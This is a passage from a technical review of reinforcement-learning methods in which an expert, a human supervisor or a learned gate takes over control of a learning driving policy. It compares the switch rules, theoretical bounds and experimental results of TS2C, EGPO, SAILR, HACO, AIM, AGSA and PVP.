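Xue and colleagues also argue that the value-based switch has the better guarantee, because its bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at this discount, while the action bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000. But the two thresholds have different units. In the action rule, $\varepsilon$ is a logarithm of a probability. In the value rule, it is an amount of return that already includes the later consequences of the learner's action, so it can be as large as $100R_{\max}$. The comparison therefore shows only that, with both thresholds held fixed, the action bound loosens faster as the discount approaches 1. The overtaking example and the experiments are better evidence of which switch loses less return at the thresholds people would use.

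### Strong, medium and weak experts

For the main experiments, Xue and colleagues trained a driving policy with PPO and saved it at three stages, to serve as strong, medium and weak experts. They used the usual MetaDrive training and test scenes and averaged four runs. Learners trained with TS2C converged within 200,000 steps whichever expert they had, and earned more reward in the test scenes than imperfect experts did. Learners did much worse with a medium or weak expert if they were trained with EGPO or with Importance Advising, an older method in which the expert takes over when the Q-values of its possible actions differ widely. TS2C also had the fewest safety violations during training of the three methods.

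The methods differ in more than the switch, so these results alone do not show that the value comparison caused the difference in performance. Xue and colleagues tested this more directly in a separate experiment by putting an action-based switch into TS2C itself, and performance was poor.

The experiments also varied how the expert was trained. EGPO performed very badly with an expert trained by soft actor-critic, although that expert did not necessarily drive badly. Its choices were less random than the PPO expert's, so it gave low probability to almost everything the learner proposed, which led to frequent takeovers. This is the effect of a small $\sigma$ in EGPO's rule. TS2C does not use the expert's action probabilities when it compares returns, and it worked with experts trained by PPO, soft actor-critic and behaviour cloning.

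EGPO, which decides when to switch by comparing actions, scored highest on a simulated pendulum with a single control. It struggled on the other two tasks, simulated walking and hopping robots, while TS2C beat soft actor-critic on all three. Xue and colleagues suggest that the best action for the pendulum is close to the expert's, so the learner needs only small corrections. By the same reasoning, an action-based switch should work well in driving when the expert is already nearly as good as the learner could become.

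The low takeover rate of TS2C is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xue and colleagues chose both thresholds to keep the average rate below 5%. A designer could get a low rate from almost any switch by loosening it. The rate is still informative, because the learner drove well with that little help.

A learner that eventually outperforms a weak expert may still be unsafe while training with it. Near a hazard, a poor expert has a low expected return because it would probably crash too. The learner's dangerous action then has an expected return not much lower than the expert's, so the switch allows it. If the switch does intervene, it gives control to an expert that cannot handle the situation.

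### Comparing risks instead of returns

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, describe a method called SAILR, whose switch ignores the driving reward and compares risks. In place of an expert driver it has a backup policy $\mu$, which only has to be safe from the states where a trip begins. It may be useless at reaching the destination. Let $\overline Q(s,a)$ be an estimate of the probability of ending in an unsafe state if the learner takes action $a$ and the backup then takes over, with later failures discounted. The backup takes control when

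$$\overline{Q}(s,a) - \overline{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where $\overline Q(s,\mu)$ is the estimated risk if the backup acts immediately. This $\eta$ is a permitted increase in risk, unrelated to EGPO's confidence level. The rule applies to the action the learner has actually proposed, so a rare swerve cannot hide in an average.

A simpler rule would set a fixed limit on $\overline Q(s,a)$. The following example uses invented risks, a fixed limit of 0.10 and a relative limit of 0.05. When a car is skidding towards a barrier, the backup might crash with probability 0.60, and the learner's action might lead to a crash with probability 0.55. Under the fixed limit, the backup takes over although it is more likely to crash, while the relative limit leaves the learner in control. On an empty road, the backup's risk might be 0.01 and the risk of the learner's action 0.08. The fixed limit allows this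 eightfold increase in risk, whereas the relative limit triggers a takeover.

The relative rule also ensures that in every state the learner has at least one action that will not trigger a takeover, because the least risky action available is never riskier than the backup's average. SAILR penalises takeovers, and the learner can avoid the penalty only if such an action exists.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that had to follow a circle without leaving a smaller region, and on a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, that had to keep one segment of its body within a range of heights. The point robot's backup braked. The risk estimate used a cost that rose as the robot approached the unsafe region, so that the backup would take over earlier. SAILR committed far fewer violations during training than three constrained learning methods, even when it calculated risk with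 a biased model of the robot.

One switch for the half-cheetah used only the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation in training, but the learner was consistently unsafe once the switch was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this rule left some states with no acceptable action. Switches that simulated several steps ahead produced learners that remained safe.

SAILR was not tested on driving in that work, and a backup policy is harder to find in traffic. Braking to a halt makes a point robot safe, but on a motorway it may cause a rear-end collision.

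### A tolerance that grows during training

Early in training, a learner that departs from the expert's choice is usually making a mistake. Later, the departure may be an improvement. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex*, therefore loosen the switch over time. The expert takes over when the Q-value of its action exceeds that of the learner's action by more than

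$$0.5\,(1-\tau), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,n/3-10}}$$

where $n$ counts training episodes. Training lasts 300,000 steps, or 60 episodes of 5,000 steps. The tolerance starts at practically zero, reaches 0.02 after 20 episodes, 0.25 after 30 and 0.48 after 40, and then levels off at 0.5. Zhou and colleagues describe takeovers as falling to zero, but the formula does not guarantee it. An action that costs more than 0.5 points still triggers one at the end of training.

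Their learner drives on a three-lane motorway in CARLA and chooses between following the car ahead, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right. Separate controllers handle speed and steering. They trained two of their three experts in Highway-Env, a much simpler simulator, and the third in CARLA itself. A successful trip is one kilometre without a collision, and the results are averages over six evaluations of 200 trips:

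| Expert | Expert's success | Learner's success |
|---|---|---|
| Highway-Env, 400,000 steps | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Highway-Env, 200,000 steps | 80.7% | 91.8% |
| CARLA, 400,000 steps | 66.0% | 74.4% |

Every learner did better than its expert, but better experts still produced better learners. These results are less favourable than TS2C's in MetaDrive, where expert quality made little difference. The learner with the weakest expert did worse than a PPO learner that had no expert and completed 83.8% of its trips. The PPO learner had 500,000 steps of training, so the weak expert may not fully explain the gap.

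The learner's network receives the expert's proposed action as part of its input, which complicates these comparisons. The scores therefore probably describe a learner that still had the expert's advice, even if the expert could no longer take over. That advice may account for some of the link between expert quality and learner quality.

When Zhou and colleagues stopped reducing the expert's influence over time, the learner with the best expert scored 80.1% instead of 94.7%, well below the expert itself. This supports giving the learner more freedom as it improves, but the drop can't be attributed to the growing tolerance alone, because the same schedule also weakens two parts of the training objective that pull the learner towards the expert. Their own PPO-based version of TS2C reached 87.8%. Their full method had several other additions, so the difference between the two doesn't measure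 the effect of the switch alone.

### Rewards and estimation errors

A switch that compares returns is limited by the quality of its reward function. In the TS2C experiments, the reward covers speed, distance and a bonus for arrival, with no stated penalty for a collision. A crash therefore lowers the Q-value only through lost progress, and the switch could allow a scrape that lowers it by less than 1.2 points. Xue and colleagues also define a version that subtracts a multiple of the safety cost from the reward, which would make the switch respond to collisions directly but requires someone to choose the multiple. SAILR avoids that choice, but its switch will not stop a learner that is safe but makes no progress.

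The return bound assumes exact Q-values, but in practice they are estimates. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, the calculated loss can be wrong by up to $2\delta$, because the expert's value and the learner's can each be wrong by $\delta$. An error of one point in each could turn a threshold of 1.2 into an effective threshold of up to 3.2 and raise the permitted loss from 120 points to 320. Errors that affect all actions in a state equally cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. In SAILR, an error of at most $\delta$ in the risk estimates has much the same effect as raising the permitted increase in risk by up to $(1+\gamma)\delta$, which is nearly twice the error.

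Averaging ten networks reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share because they trained on the same data. Shared errors are most likely in states the expert rarely enters, including many just before a crash. The variance trigger does not help if all ten networks are wrong in the same way.

Another problem is that Zhou and colleagues' Q-values come from one simulator while the learner drives in another. A lane change takes two steps in Highway-Env and 10 to 20 in CARLA, and a kilometre takes fewer than 150 steps in Highway-Env and nearly 1,500 in CARLA. A return discounted over a fixed number of steps therefore covers a much shorter stretch of road in CARLA. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect value estimates can teach the learner wrong information, and they rely on gradually reducing the expert's influence to limit the damage.

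TS2C as it stands cannot be used without a reward, which Xue and colleagues name as its main limitation. Even with a reward, using a human expert is harder in practice because the expert must first drive for 50,000 warm-up steps, almost three hours at the step length of the EGPO experiments, before the switch can be used.

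## Human takeovers and systems that learn when to ask for help

A human supervisor doesn't need a reward function or 50,000 warm-up steps to see that the learner is about to hit a van. In a human-gated system such as HACO, the supervisor's judgement determines the set $A(s)$ of accepted actions instead of a formula, so the set can change as the person tires or comes to trust the learner. People also react late and can concentrate only for a limited time.

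### One supervisor with a wheel and a paddle

HG-DAgger (Kelly et al., 2019) is an early human-gated version of DAgger. The person lets the learner drive, takes over when necessary and brings the car back to a safe state, rather than labelling every state. The learner then clones the person's driving from those takeovers. It does not learn from its own driving, and the training does not discourage takeovers.

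HACO also uses the learner's driving and penalises takeovers. Its supervisor presses a paddle beside the steering wheel when an accident seems close, then drives with the wheel and pedals. A training session lasts about 50 minutes, and participants rest for at least three hours afterwards. People do the driving task well themselves, reaching the destination on 98% of trips in an hour of human driving recorded for the same study.

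HACO's learner completed 83% of its test trips, compared with 4% for HG-DAgger. Intervention Weighted Regression, which resembles HG-DAgger but gives takeovers extra weight in training, reached 64%. Li and colleagues conclude that HG-DAgger failed to learn from takeovers that were few but important. They ran the two older methods only once each because human time was scarce.

### Many short takeovers or a few long ones

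A supervisor can step in rarely and drive a long stretch each time, or step in often and hand back control quickly. Li and colleagues asked participants to try both. The learner completed 83% of its test trips after frequent short takeovers and 40% after rare long ones. Collision costs were similar, at 0.79 and 0.87 per trip.

The 83% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, while the 40% comes from a single run. The 43-point gap is probably too large to be chance, but one session isn't enough to tell how much of it is due to the strategy and how much to how well that person supervised.

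A plausible mechanism is that HACO applies the takeover penalty only at the first step of each takeover. Fifty takeovers of 10 steps therefore mark fifty of the learner's actions as bad, while ten takeovers of 50 steps mark only ten, although both record 500 steps of human driving. A long takeover is also mostly ordinary driving after the danger has passed.

Tests on simulated robots give some support for short takeovers. Xue, An and Yan varied the length of each takeover in AGSA, their method from *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. Lengthening takeovers from 4 steps to 10 cut the average score of a hopping robot from 94 to 31 and that of a walking robot from 118 to 64. They attribute this to long takeovers moving the training data away from the states the learner reaches by itself. The experts in this test were programs, some of them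 deliberately weak, so a longer takeover also gave a weak expert more time to make the robot fall.

### What a takeover means

Human takeovers are harder to interpret than EGPO takeovers, which happen only when the expert gives the learner's action a low probability. A person may take over because a crash is coming, because they dislike how the car is driving, or because their foot touched a pedal by accident.

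Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, studied takeovers on a route where none was necessary. Their 43 participants, all regular users of driver assistance, drove a simulated country road with a system that controlled only the car's speed. It kept to the speed limit and slowed for bends. The drivers still overrode it 55% of the time on average, including time spent at a speed they had set above or below the system's choice. Pedal presses alone accounted for 22%.

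A recording from an earlier road study shows the difficulty for a learner. As the car slowed for two successive speed limits, the driver pressed the accelerator four times. The driver later explained that the car should have slowed later and more smoothly. A learner that cloned this takeover would learn four bursts of acceleration, and one that treated it as a sign of danger would be even further from what the driver wanted.

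When Schwager and colleagues let the system adjust its speed after each drive, the share of time with new interventions fell to 23%, and 34 of the 43 drivers were more satisfied with it. Everyone drove the fixed system first, so practice may explain part of the change. The system also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found those hard to undo.

The 55% figure would not carry over to a HACO session, where the supervisor's job is to prevent accidents. But a supervisor who merely finds the learner too slow can press the same paddle. Schwager and colleagues suggest classifying the reason for each takeover and learning only from those that a driver repeats over several trips. That makes sense for comfort, but in safety training it could discard the most valuable examples, since a particular near-collision may happen only once.

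### Late reactions

Zhang and Cho allowed one second for taking hold of the wheel. In that time, a car at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres, and a learner that acts ten times a second makes ten more decisions.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, include this delay in a model of how people drive just after taking over. If the driver decides on an action $a$ and the delay is $t_d$, the action that reaches the vehicle at time $t$ is

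$$a_t^{\text{exec}} = a_{t-t_d}$$

The simulated driver also misjudges distances, especially to cars further away, and reacts strongly to objects that approach fast. In a study with 41 people, the model predicted hazardous takeovers earlier when it updated these limits from each driver's actions than when it kept them fixed.

Delay can also cause the wrong action to be blamed. Suppose the learner swerves at step 100 and is already steering back when the person takes over at step 110. The correction is then recorded as the action that caused the takeover. When Li and colleagues gave every takeover the same penalty, the trained car never left its starting point, which they attribute to such mistimed signals. HACO therefore bases the penalty on how much the learner's action differs from the person's. The correction at step 110 then receives little or no penalty if the person steers the same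 way. The swerve at step 100 is blamed only indirectly, as the learner learns which earlier actions tend to lead to penalties.

Schwager and colleagues instead move the start of the takeover backwards. If a pedal intervention covers the positions $d_0$ to $d_n$ along the road, each position $d_i$ becomes

$$d_i' = d_i - 0.5\,(d_n - d_i)$$

If a driver intervenes between 200 and 300 metres, the system applies the intervention from 150 to 300 metres. It moves the starting point back by at most three seconds of driving. Because people tend to overcorrect, the system then averages the driver's speed with its own. Moving the starting point works for a car that repeats the same route, but in changing traffic the right action at 200 metres may be wrong at 150.

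### Learning from a person's past decisions

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues proposed training a classifier to relieve the human supervisor. The supervisor first blocks the learner's dangerous actions, and the classifier learns from these decisions to predict whether the supervisor would block a proposed action in a given state. The classifier then does the blocking. Its training data reflect the supervisor's knowledge but also their habits, including late reactions and needless caution.

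Xue and colleagues describe a later method, failure prediction, that also learns from human interventions. In one MetaDrive trip, it predicted a high probability of takeover while the car was driving safely near a hazard. They think the people whose interventions it learned from had been too cautious near hazards.

ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in the same year as LazyDAgger, requests help in unfamiliar or risky states rather than copying a supervisor's timing. Like EnsembleDAgger, it uses disagreement between several copies of the learner to detect unfamiliar states. To assess risk, it learns a value that reflects how likely the learner is to reach its goal, which requires a signal for success. It requests help when disagreement is too high or the value is too low, and the designer specifies in advance how often the expert should help.

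*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* objects that a learner's familiarity with a state is a poor measure of how well it will act there. The learner can make the same mistake many times in a familiar state, and its copies may all agree on the mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a car ahead suddenly turns right, and the disagreement between the copies gives no warning.

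The paper's own method, AIM, trains a score $Q^I(s,a)$ on states where the expert has driven. The target is −1 for the expert's action $a_E$. For the learner's current proposal $a$, the target is +1 if it differs too much from the expert's action:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q^I(s,a_E)+1\right)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left[\lVert a-a_E\rVert^2>\epsilon\right]\left(Q^I(s,a)-1\right)^2\right]$$

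The training also passes each state's score back to the state before it, so the score can rise before the learner reaches the place where it goes wrong. Without this step, the learner's success rate dropped from 82% to 57%.

After two trips under full supervision, AIM requests a takeover whenever the score exceeds a threshold, $\beta$. To set $\beta$, AIM scores the actions the learner would currently propose in all the states recorded while the learner was driving, then chooses the value that 5% of those scores exceed. After a takeover, the expert drives until the squared difference between the expert's action and the learner's is no more than $\epsilon$.

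According to the paper, requests become rarer automatically because the scores fall as the learner improves. But the threshold $\beta$ falls too, since it is always set so that the top 5% of recorded states score above it. Requests can therefore only become rarer if the learner's current situations score lower than the older ones in its record. In the MetaDrive test, the expert drove 24% of all steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, although AIM requested less help early in training.

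AIM's learner, though, completed 82% of its test trips, almost as many as the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger's learner completed 58%, EnsembleDAgger's 60% and HG-DAgger's 61%. Two features of the experiment limit how far these results apply to human supervision.

No people took part in the experiments. The expert was a driving program, and even in the two supervised trips it decided when to take over by comparing actions, which is the rule AIM's score is built to predict. Whether AIM can also predict takeovers by a person who is tired, late or impatient remains untested.

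The experiment also counts the expert's effort differently for the two methods. Each was allowed 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. HG-DAgger uses up a step whenever the car is driving, because someone has to watch the whole time, while AIM uses one only when the expert drives. AIM's learner could therefore drive almost four times as far before reaching the limit. This is fair if the expert can do something else between requests and still take over at once. A program can do that, but a person who looks up from other work in a car moving at 20 metres per second may make unsafe first steering and pedal inputs, which is the problem Sun and colleagues study.

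### Asking people to judge the requests

In AGSA, a separate program called the gating agent requests takeovers, and the person judges afterwards whether they were worthwhile. People therefore do not have to show by example when to take over. Xue and colleagues reason that people are better at comparing two results than at making the right decision under time pressure.

The gating agent has two options in each state, to request a takeover or to leave the learner in control. It estimates the long-term value $Q_g$ of each and requests a takeover when

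$$Q_g(s,\text{request}) > Q_g(s,\text{leave})$$

The person drives for a fixed number of steps and then answers two questions. Did this moment deserve a takeover? And was this stretch of driving better than the one in the previous takeover? The answers to the second question train a reward model, which assigns a total score $R$ to each stretch $\sigma$ so that

$$P(\sigma \text{ better than } \sigma') = \frac{e^{R(\sigma)}}{e^{R(\sigma)}+e^{R(\sigma')}}$$

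A stretch of driving that scores one point higher than another should be preferred 73% of the time. The gating agent's reward combines these scores with the answer to the first question. The learner does not imitate the person, so it does not directly copy bad human driving. Its reward is −1 for the step before each request and 0 for its other steps.

The method is weakest when the gating agent does not request a needed takeover. The person gives feedback only on requests, so they do not directly judge dangerous moments where the agent did not ask for help. The reward model has to fill this gap, but it learned from stretches driven by people. Xue and colleagues found that it was too unreliable on the learner's own driving to train the learner.

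Unlike AIM, AGSA has been tried with real people in MetaDrive. They were students who drove with a keyboard and knew little or nothing about the simulator. To imitate remote control, Xue and colleagues added random delays and changes of speed. The comparison included two other human-gated methods, PVP, which is related to HACO, and RLIF, which penalises the learner's last action before each takeover. Each result is an average of three runs:

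| Method | What starts a takeover | Steps that involve the person | Safety violations in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement between copies | 87% | 55 | 0% |
| Failure prediction | Prediction from past takeovers | 47% | 66 | 0% |
| PVP | The person | 100% | 64 | 17% |
| RLIF | The person | 100% | 63 | 19% |
| AGSA | Gating agent trained on feedback | 40% | 51 | 40% |

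The participants also found AGSA less tiring. On a scale up to 5, they rated the concentration it required at 1.6, against 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF, and their stress at 2.0, against 3.5 and 4.3. Xue and colleagues attribute this partly to participants no longer feeling directly responsible for safety violations, although someone would still have to be responsible on a real road.

The table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the gating agent, because the learners also trained in different ways. EnsembleDAgger's learner cloned the students' flawed driving, which AGSA's learner ignored. A test on simulated robots, with programs in place of people, varied only the gate. On the walking robot, the average score was 118 with the gating agent, 18 with EnsembleDAgger's rule and 6 with failure prediction. On the hopping robot, the scores were much closer, at 94, 81 and 90. The gate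 evidently matters on some tasks, but nobody has run the same test on driving.

AGSA's learner still failed on 60% of its trips, and all the methods did badly by the standards of other MetaDrive experiments. EnsembleDAgger had a success rate of 60% in the AIM experiment, where the expert was a program, and 0% with the students. PVP's success rates were 62% and 17%. The settings differed in several ways, including the deliberate delays, so the drop can't be attributed only to the difference between people and programs. But it is large enough that results obtained with a program as the expert shouldn't be assumed to hold with people.

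### Predicted takeovers and learned timing

Some systems from 2026 keep the takeover after the person has left. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, first collect human corrections in CARLA. People watch the car and correct it with a keyboard when it makes a mistake. A rule also calls for a takeover when the following sum exceeds a threshold:

$$0.2\,\max(0,\ d_{\min}-d) + 0.4\,|e| + 0.4\,\bigl(1-\cos(s,\hat s)\bigr)$$

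The first term grows as the car's distance $d$ from the nearest obstacle falls below a reference distance. The second measures the car's deviation $e$ from its path, and the third measures the difference between its state $s$ and the expected state $\hat s$.

A network then learns two things from camera images and the car's motion: what a person would do, and the probability $P$ that a takeover is needed. When the finished system drives, it blends the imitated human action $a_H$ with the original program's action $a_B$:

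$$a = P\,a_H + (1-P)\,a_B$$

Blending avoids a sudden change of control, but the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If the original program would pass an obstacle on the left with a steering value of −0.3, and the imitated human would pass it on the right with 0.3, then blending with $P = 0.5$ gives a steering value of 0 and sends the car straight at the obstacle, whereas a switch would pick one side.

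The addition raised the driving score of LMDrive, a driving program based on a language model, from 27.0 to 35.6 on long routes. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a score for avoiding violations. On long routes the violation-avoidance score fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so the gain came from completing more of the route. On shorter routes, both parts improved.

Driving experience made little difference. With corrections from inexperienced drivers, the score was 34.5 instead of 35.6. Shi and colleagues explain that the mistakes were obvious enough for almost anyone to correct. The number of corrections mattered more. With at most 1,500 frames of human intervention, the score on long routes was 26.5, slightly below that of LMDrive alone. Shi and colleagues suspect that the network had too few examples to predict takeovers properly. A takeover predictor may therefore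 need many human corrections before it reduces the work people have to do.

Deciding when to hand control back is a separate problem, and the most developed answer comes from robotics. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A scheduler learns the value of giving control to each of three controllers: the learner, one that guides the arm back to a demonstrated path, and one that follows a program written for the task.

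A scheduler like this can keep choosing the reliable helpers and never collect evidence that the learner has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore periodically makes the learner work without help. These periods grow longer after repeated success and shorter after the arm strays too far or a person has to step in for safety. As the learner's success on one task rose from 0 to 88%, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

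People controlled the arm for only 0.77% of training steps, compared with 14% for the best earlier method. But the learner received some form of help during 56% of the steps, nearly all of it automatic. Human effort fell because other controllers provided the help. Without the task program, the learner failed completely on both tasks in that test. A car would need a driving program good enough to perform rescues, which EGPO assumes is available from the start. The unassisted periods would also be harder to justify in traffic, where a person may not have time to stop a failed attempt.

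### When the supervisor is wrong

A takeover can prevent an accident and still be poor driving. HACO's supervisors usually intervened by slowing the car down, and Li and colleagues report that their learners became slow drivers and gave way too often at junctions. Heavy braking also forces the cars behind to brake.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, add a signal for this effect, which a supervisor concentrating on the road ahead could easily overlook. As in HACO, a person takes over in dangerous situations and the learner pays for takeovers. A second cost, which Huang and colleagues call implicit intervention, rises when the learner disturbs a line of simulated human-driven cars behind it. Each of these cars follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula of the form

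$$\text{acceleration} = F(\text{gap},\ \text{relative speed},\ \text{own speed})$$

where the gap and relative speed refer to the car in front. When the learner brakes hard, the gap behind it shrinks, the next car slows down, and the disturbance travels back along the line. Huang and colleagues report safer driving and less disturbance than with conventional methods. The extra cost needs no human attention, but the method still depends on a person to notice danger in time. They acknowledge that long supervision exhausts people.

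In a second paper from 2024, *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Huang, Sheng and Chen address this dependence by adding a physics-based driving model as a second expert. Their system estimates the value of the person's action and the model's action and uses the one with the higher estimate, so it can block a tired supervisor's mistake. They argue that the learner will then do at least as well as the physics-based model even if the human feedback gets worse. As with TS2C, this depends on the value estimates, and overestimating the person's action would let the mistake through. The physics-based model is also limited, since a car-following formula can brake for the broken-down van but needs a separate lane-changing rule to steer around it.

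## Learning from driving that two policies share

The recorded trips come from the mixed policy of learner and expert, whether a person, a formula or a trained network decides when the expert takes over. The learner must later drive without the expert. Suppose the expert takes the wheel whenever the car drifts to within half a metre of the kerb. The data will then include many drifts and recoveries, but no cases where a wheel is on the kerb. If the learner drifts further on its own, it reaches a state its training data never covered.

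The record also mixes two kinds of steps. When the learner drives, the record contains its action and what followed. During a takeover, it contains the expert's action and what followed, and many systems also store the action that the learner proposed. The outcome of that proposed action is unknown because the car never carried it out. The methods differ mostly in how they use the proposed action.

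### How far apart the two sets of states can be

Xue and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the states in the record and the states the learner would visit alone. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of driving time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Adding up the differences over all states gives 0 if two policies visit the same states equally often and 2 if they have no state in common. For the mixed policy $\hat\pi$, the learner $\pi$ and the expert $\pi_E$,

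$$\lVert d_{\hat\pi}-d_{\pi}\rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\lVert \pi_E(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1$$

The expectation is the average disagreement between the expert and the learner, and $\beta$ is the takeover rate weighted by that disagreement, so the gap is small if takeovers are rare or if the learner would have acted much like the expert.

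In the proof, the mixed policy matches the learner's policy wherever the learner has control, so the two can differ only where the expert takes over. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at the usual discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, accounts for how one different action can change everything the car encounters afterwards.

The weighting matters because a switch tends to call the expert where the two policies disagree. Suppose the expert drives 5% of the time, in states where the policies have nothing in common (a disagreement of 2), and the disagreement elsewhere is 0.1. Then $\beta$ is about 0.51, ten times the plain takeover rate. The bound is 9.9, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 2. With total disagreement during takeovers, the expert would have to drive less than about 1% of the time for the bound to fall below 2.

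The theorem assumes a switch that depends only on the state. EGPO's switch also depends on the proposed action, but the same argument works. The mixed policy moves a probability of $F(s)$ from the rejected actions to the expert's actions, which changes the action probabilities by at most $2F(s)$ in total. The gap is therefore at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted takeover rate.

If the expert does all the driving, as in behaviour cloning, $\beta$ equals 1. Xue and colleagues conclude that sharing control narrows the gap, which is plausible, but the two bounds average the disagreement over different states. The bound for cloning uses the states an expert reaches, while the bound for shared control uses the states the mixed policy reaches, where the disagreement may well be larger.

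The bound shows two ways to close the gap, though its numerical value is of little use. One is to make takeovers rarer, usually with a penalty for causing them. The other is to make the learner agree with the expert where takeovers happen, which is the aim of the following methods.

### Imitating the takeovers

HG-DAgger discards the steps that the learner drove, so its training data consist of emergencies and recoveries, apart from any demonstrations recorded beforehand. If the learner handles a long straight well, the new data include no examples of that driving from which it could learn to keep driving the same way.

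Intervention Weighted Regression can give takeovers much more weight than other steps. If takeovers make up 10% of a dataset but half of each training batch, every takeover step counts nine times as much as any other step. Li and colleagues credit this weighting for the method's lead over HG-DAgger in their MetaDrive test, 64% to 4%.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* and found a similar gap in MetaDrive, 47% against 5%. The gap in CARLA was much smaller, 60% against 47%. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is hard to tell how much the weighting helps.

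Accounts of Intervention Weighted Regression also differ. Li and colleagues write that neither it nor HG-DAgger uses the learner's own driving, while Peng and colleagues make that criticism only of HG-DAgger. They fault Intervention Weighted Regression for doing nothing to discourage the actions that people overrode. Cloning teaches the learner to brake behind the van but makes no direct use of the fact that the learner would have accelerated.

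### EGPO's conservative term

EGPO trains on every step, whoever drove. It can do so because soft actor-critic, the algorithm underneath, does not need its data to come from the learner. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves the Q-value of the executed action towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right]$$

where the logarithm rewards the learner for keeping some randomness in its driving. The target uses the action $a'$ that the learner would take next, even if the expert actually took the next one.

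This creates a problem at takeovers, because the target may rely on the value of an action that nobody has tried in that state. If the network overestimates that value, the learner will prefer the action. A learner driving without an expert would then try the action, crash and correct the estimate. Here the switch hands control to the expert every time, so the error can persist.

To counter this, EGPO borrows a term from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets. Write $\mathcal{B}$ for all recorded steps and $\mathcal{B}_E$ for the takeover steps. The Q-network minimises

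$$w\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}_E,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}_E,\,a\sim\pi_E}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[(y-Q(s,a))^2\right]$$

The first part lowers the value of the learner's actions in takeover states and raises the value of the expert's actions. Peng and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 3 in the EGPO experiments.

The half-trained policy behind the broken-down van shows the effect. It brakes with probability 0.7 and accelerates with probability 0.3. Suppose the expert always brakes here, the target for braking is 10, and the network wrongly values accelerating at 12. The first part of the loss is then

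$$3\left(0.7\,Q_{\text{brake}} + 0.3\,Q_{\text{acc}} - Q_{\text{brake}}\right) = 0.9\left(Q_{\text{acc}} - Q_{\text{brake}}\right)$$

Training deliberately overestimates the Q-value of braking, the expert's action, raising it until the squared error stops the rise at 10.9. The Q-value of accelerating keeps falling because no recorded step counteracts the fall. Once it is below the Q-value of braking, the learner shifts to braking. As the probability of accelerating approaches zero, so does the conservative term, and the Q-value of braking settles back to 10.

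Peng and colleagues removed the conservative term from EGPO and, in a separate test, the driving reward:

| Version | Success rate | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.35 |
| Without the conservative term | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.54 |
| Without the driving reward | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.26 |

They conclude that the conservative term improves performance and stabilises training, but the evidence is weak. Each row averages five runs, and if the spreads are standard deviations, the differences of 5 and 6 points in success are between one and two standard errors. Both reduced versions also had a lower average cost, but the spread is too wide to draw a conclusion from this.

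The more striking result is how little the reward contributed when the learner also had the expert's takeovers to learn from.

### Values without a reward

HACO drops the reward altogether. It keeps a Q-network, but the network's output no longer estimates a return. It is a proxy value, which ranks actions by how well they fit the person's interventions. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-Q(s,\hat a))^2 + \hat c\,\bigl(Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_E)\bigr)\right], \qquad y=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right]$$

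Here $\hat a$ is the action the car took, $\hat c$ is the takeover flag, $a$ is the learner's proposal and $a_E$ is the person's action. The target is the same as EGPO's but without $r$. It passes proxy values back from each state to the one before, so an action gains value if it leads to situations where the learner does what people approve of.

EGPO compares the expert with the learner's current policy, so the comparison stops affecting the learned values when the two agree. HACO instead compares the two actions stored at the time of the takeover. The stored pair therefore keeps lowering the value of accelerating towards the van long after the learner has stopped proposing it, and the formula sets no lower limit on that value.

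Proxy value propagation (PVP), the method of Peng and colleagues, sets one. It assigns fixed values to both actions, +1 to the person's and −1 to the learner's:

$$\hat c\left[(Q(s,a_E)-1)^2+(Q(s,a)+1)^2\right] + \left(Q(s,\hat a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)^2$$

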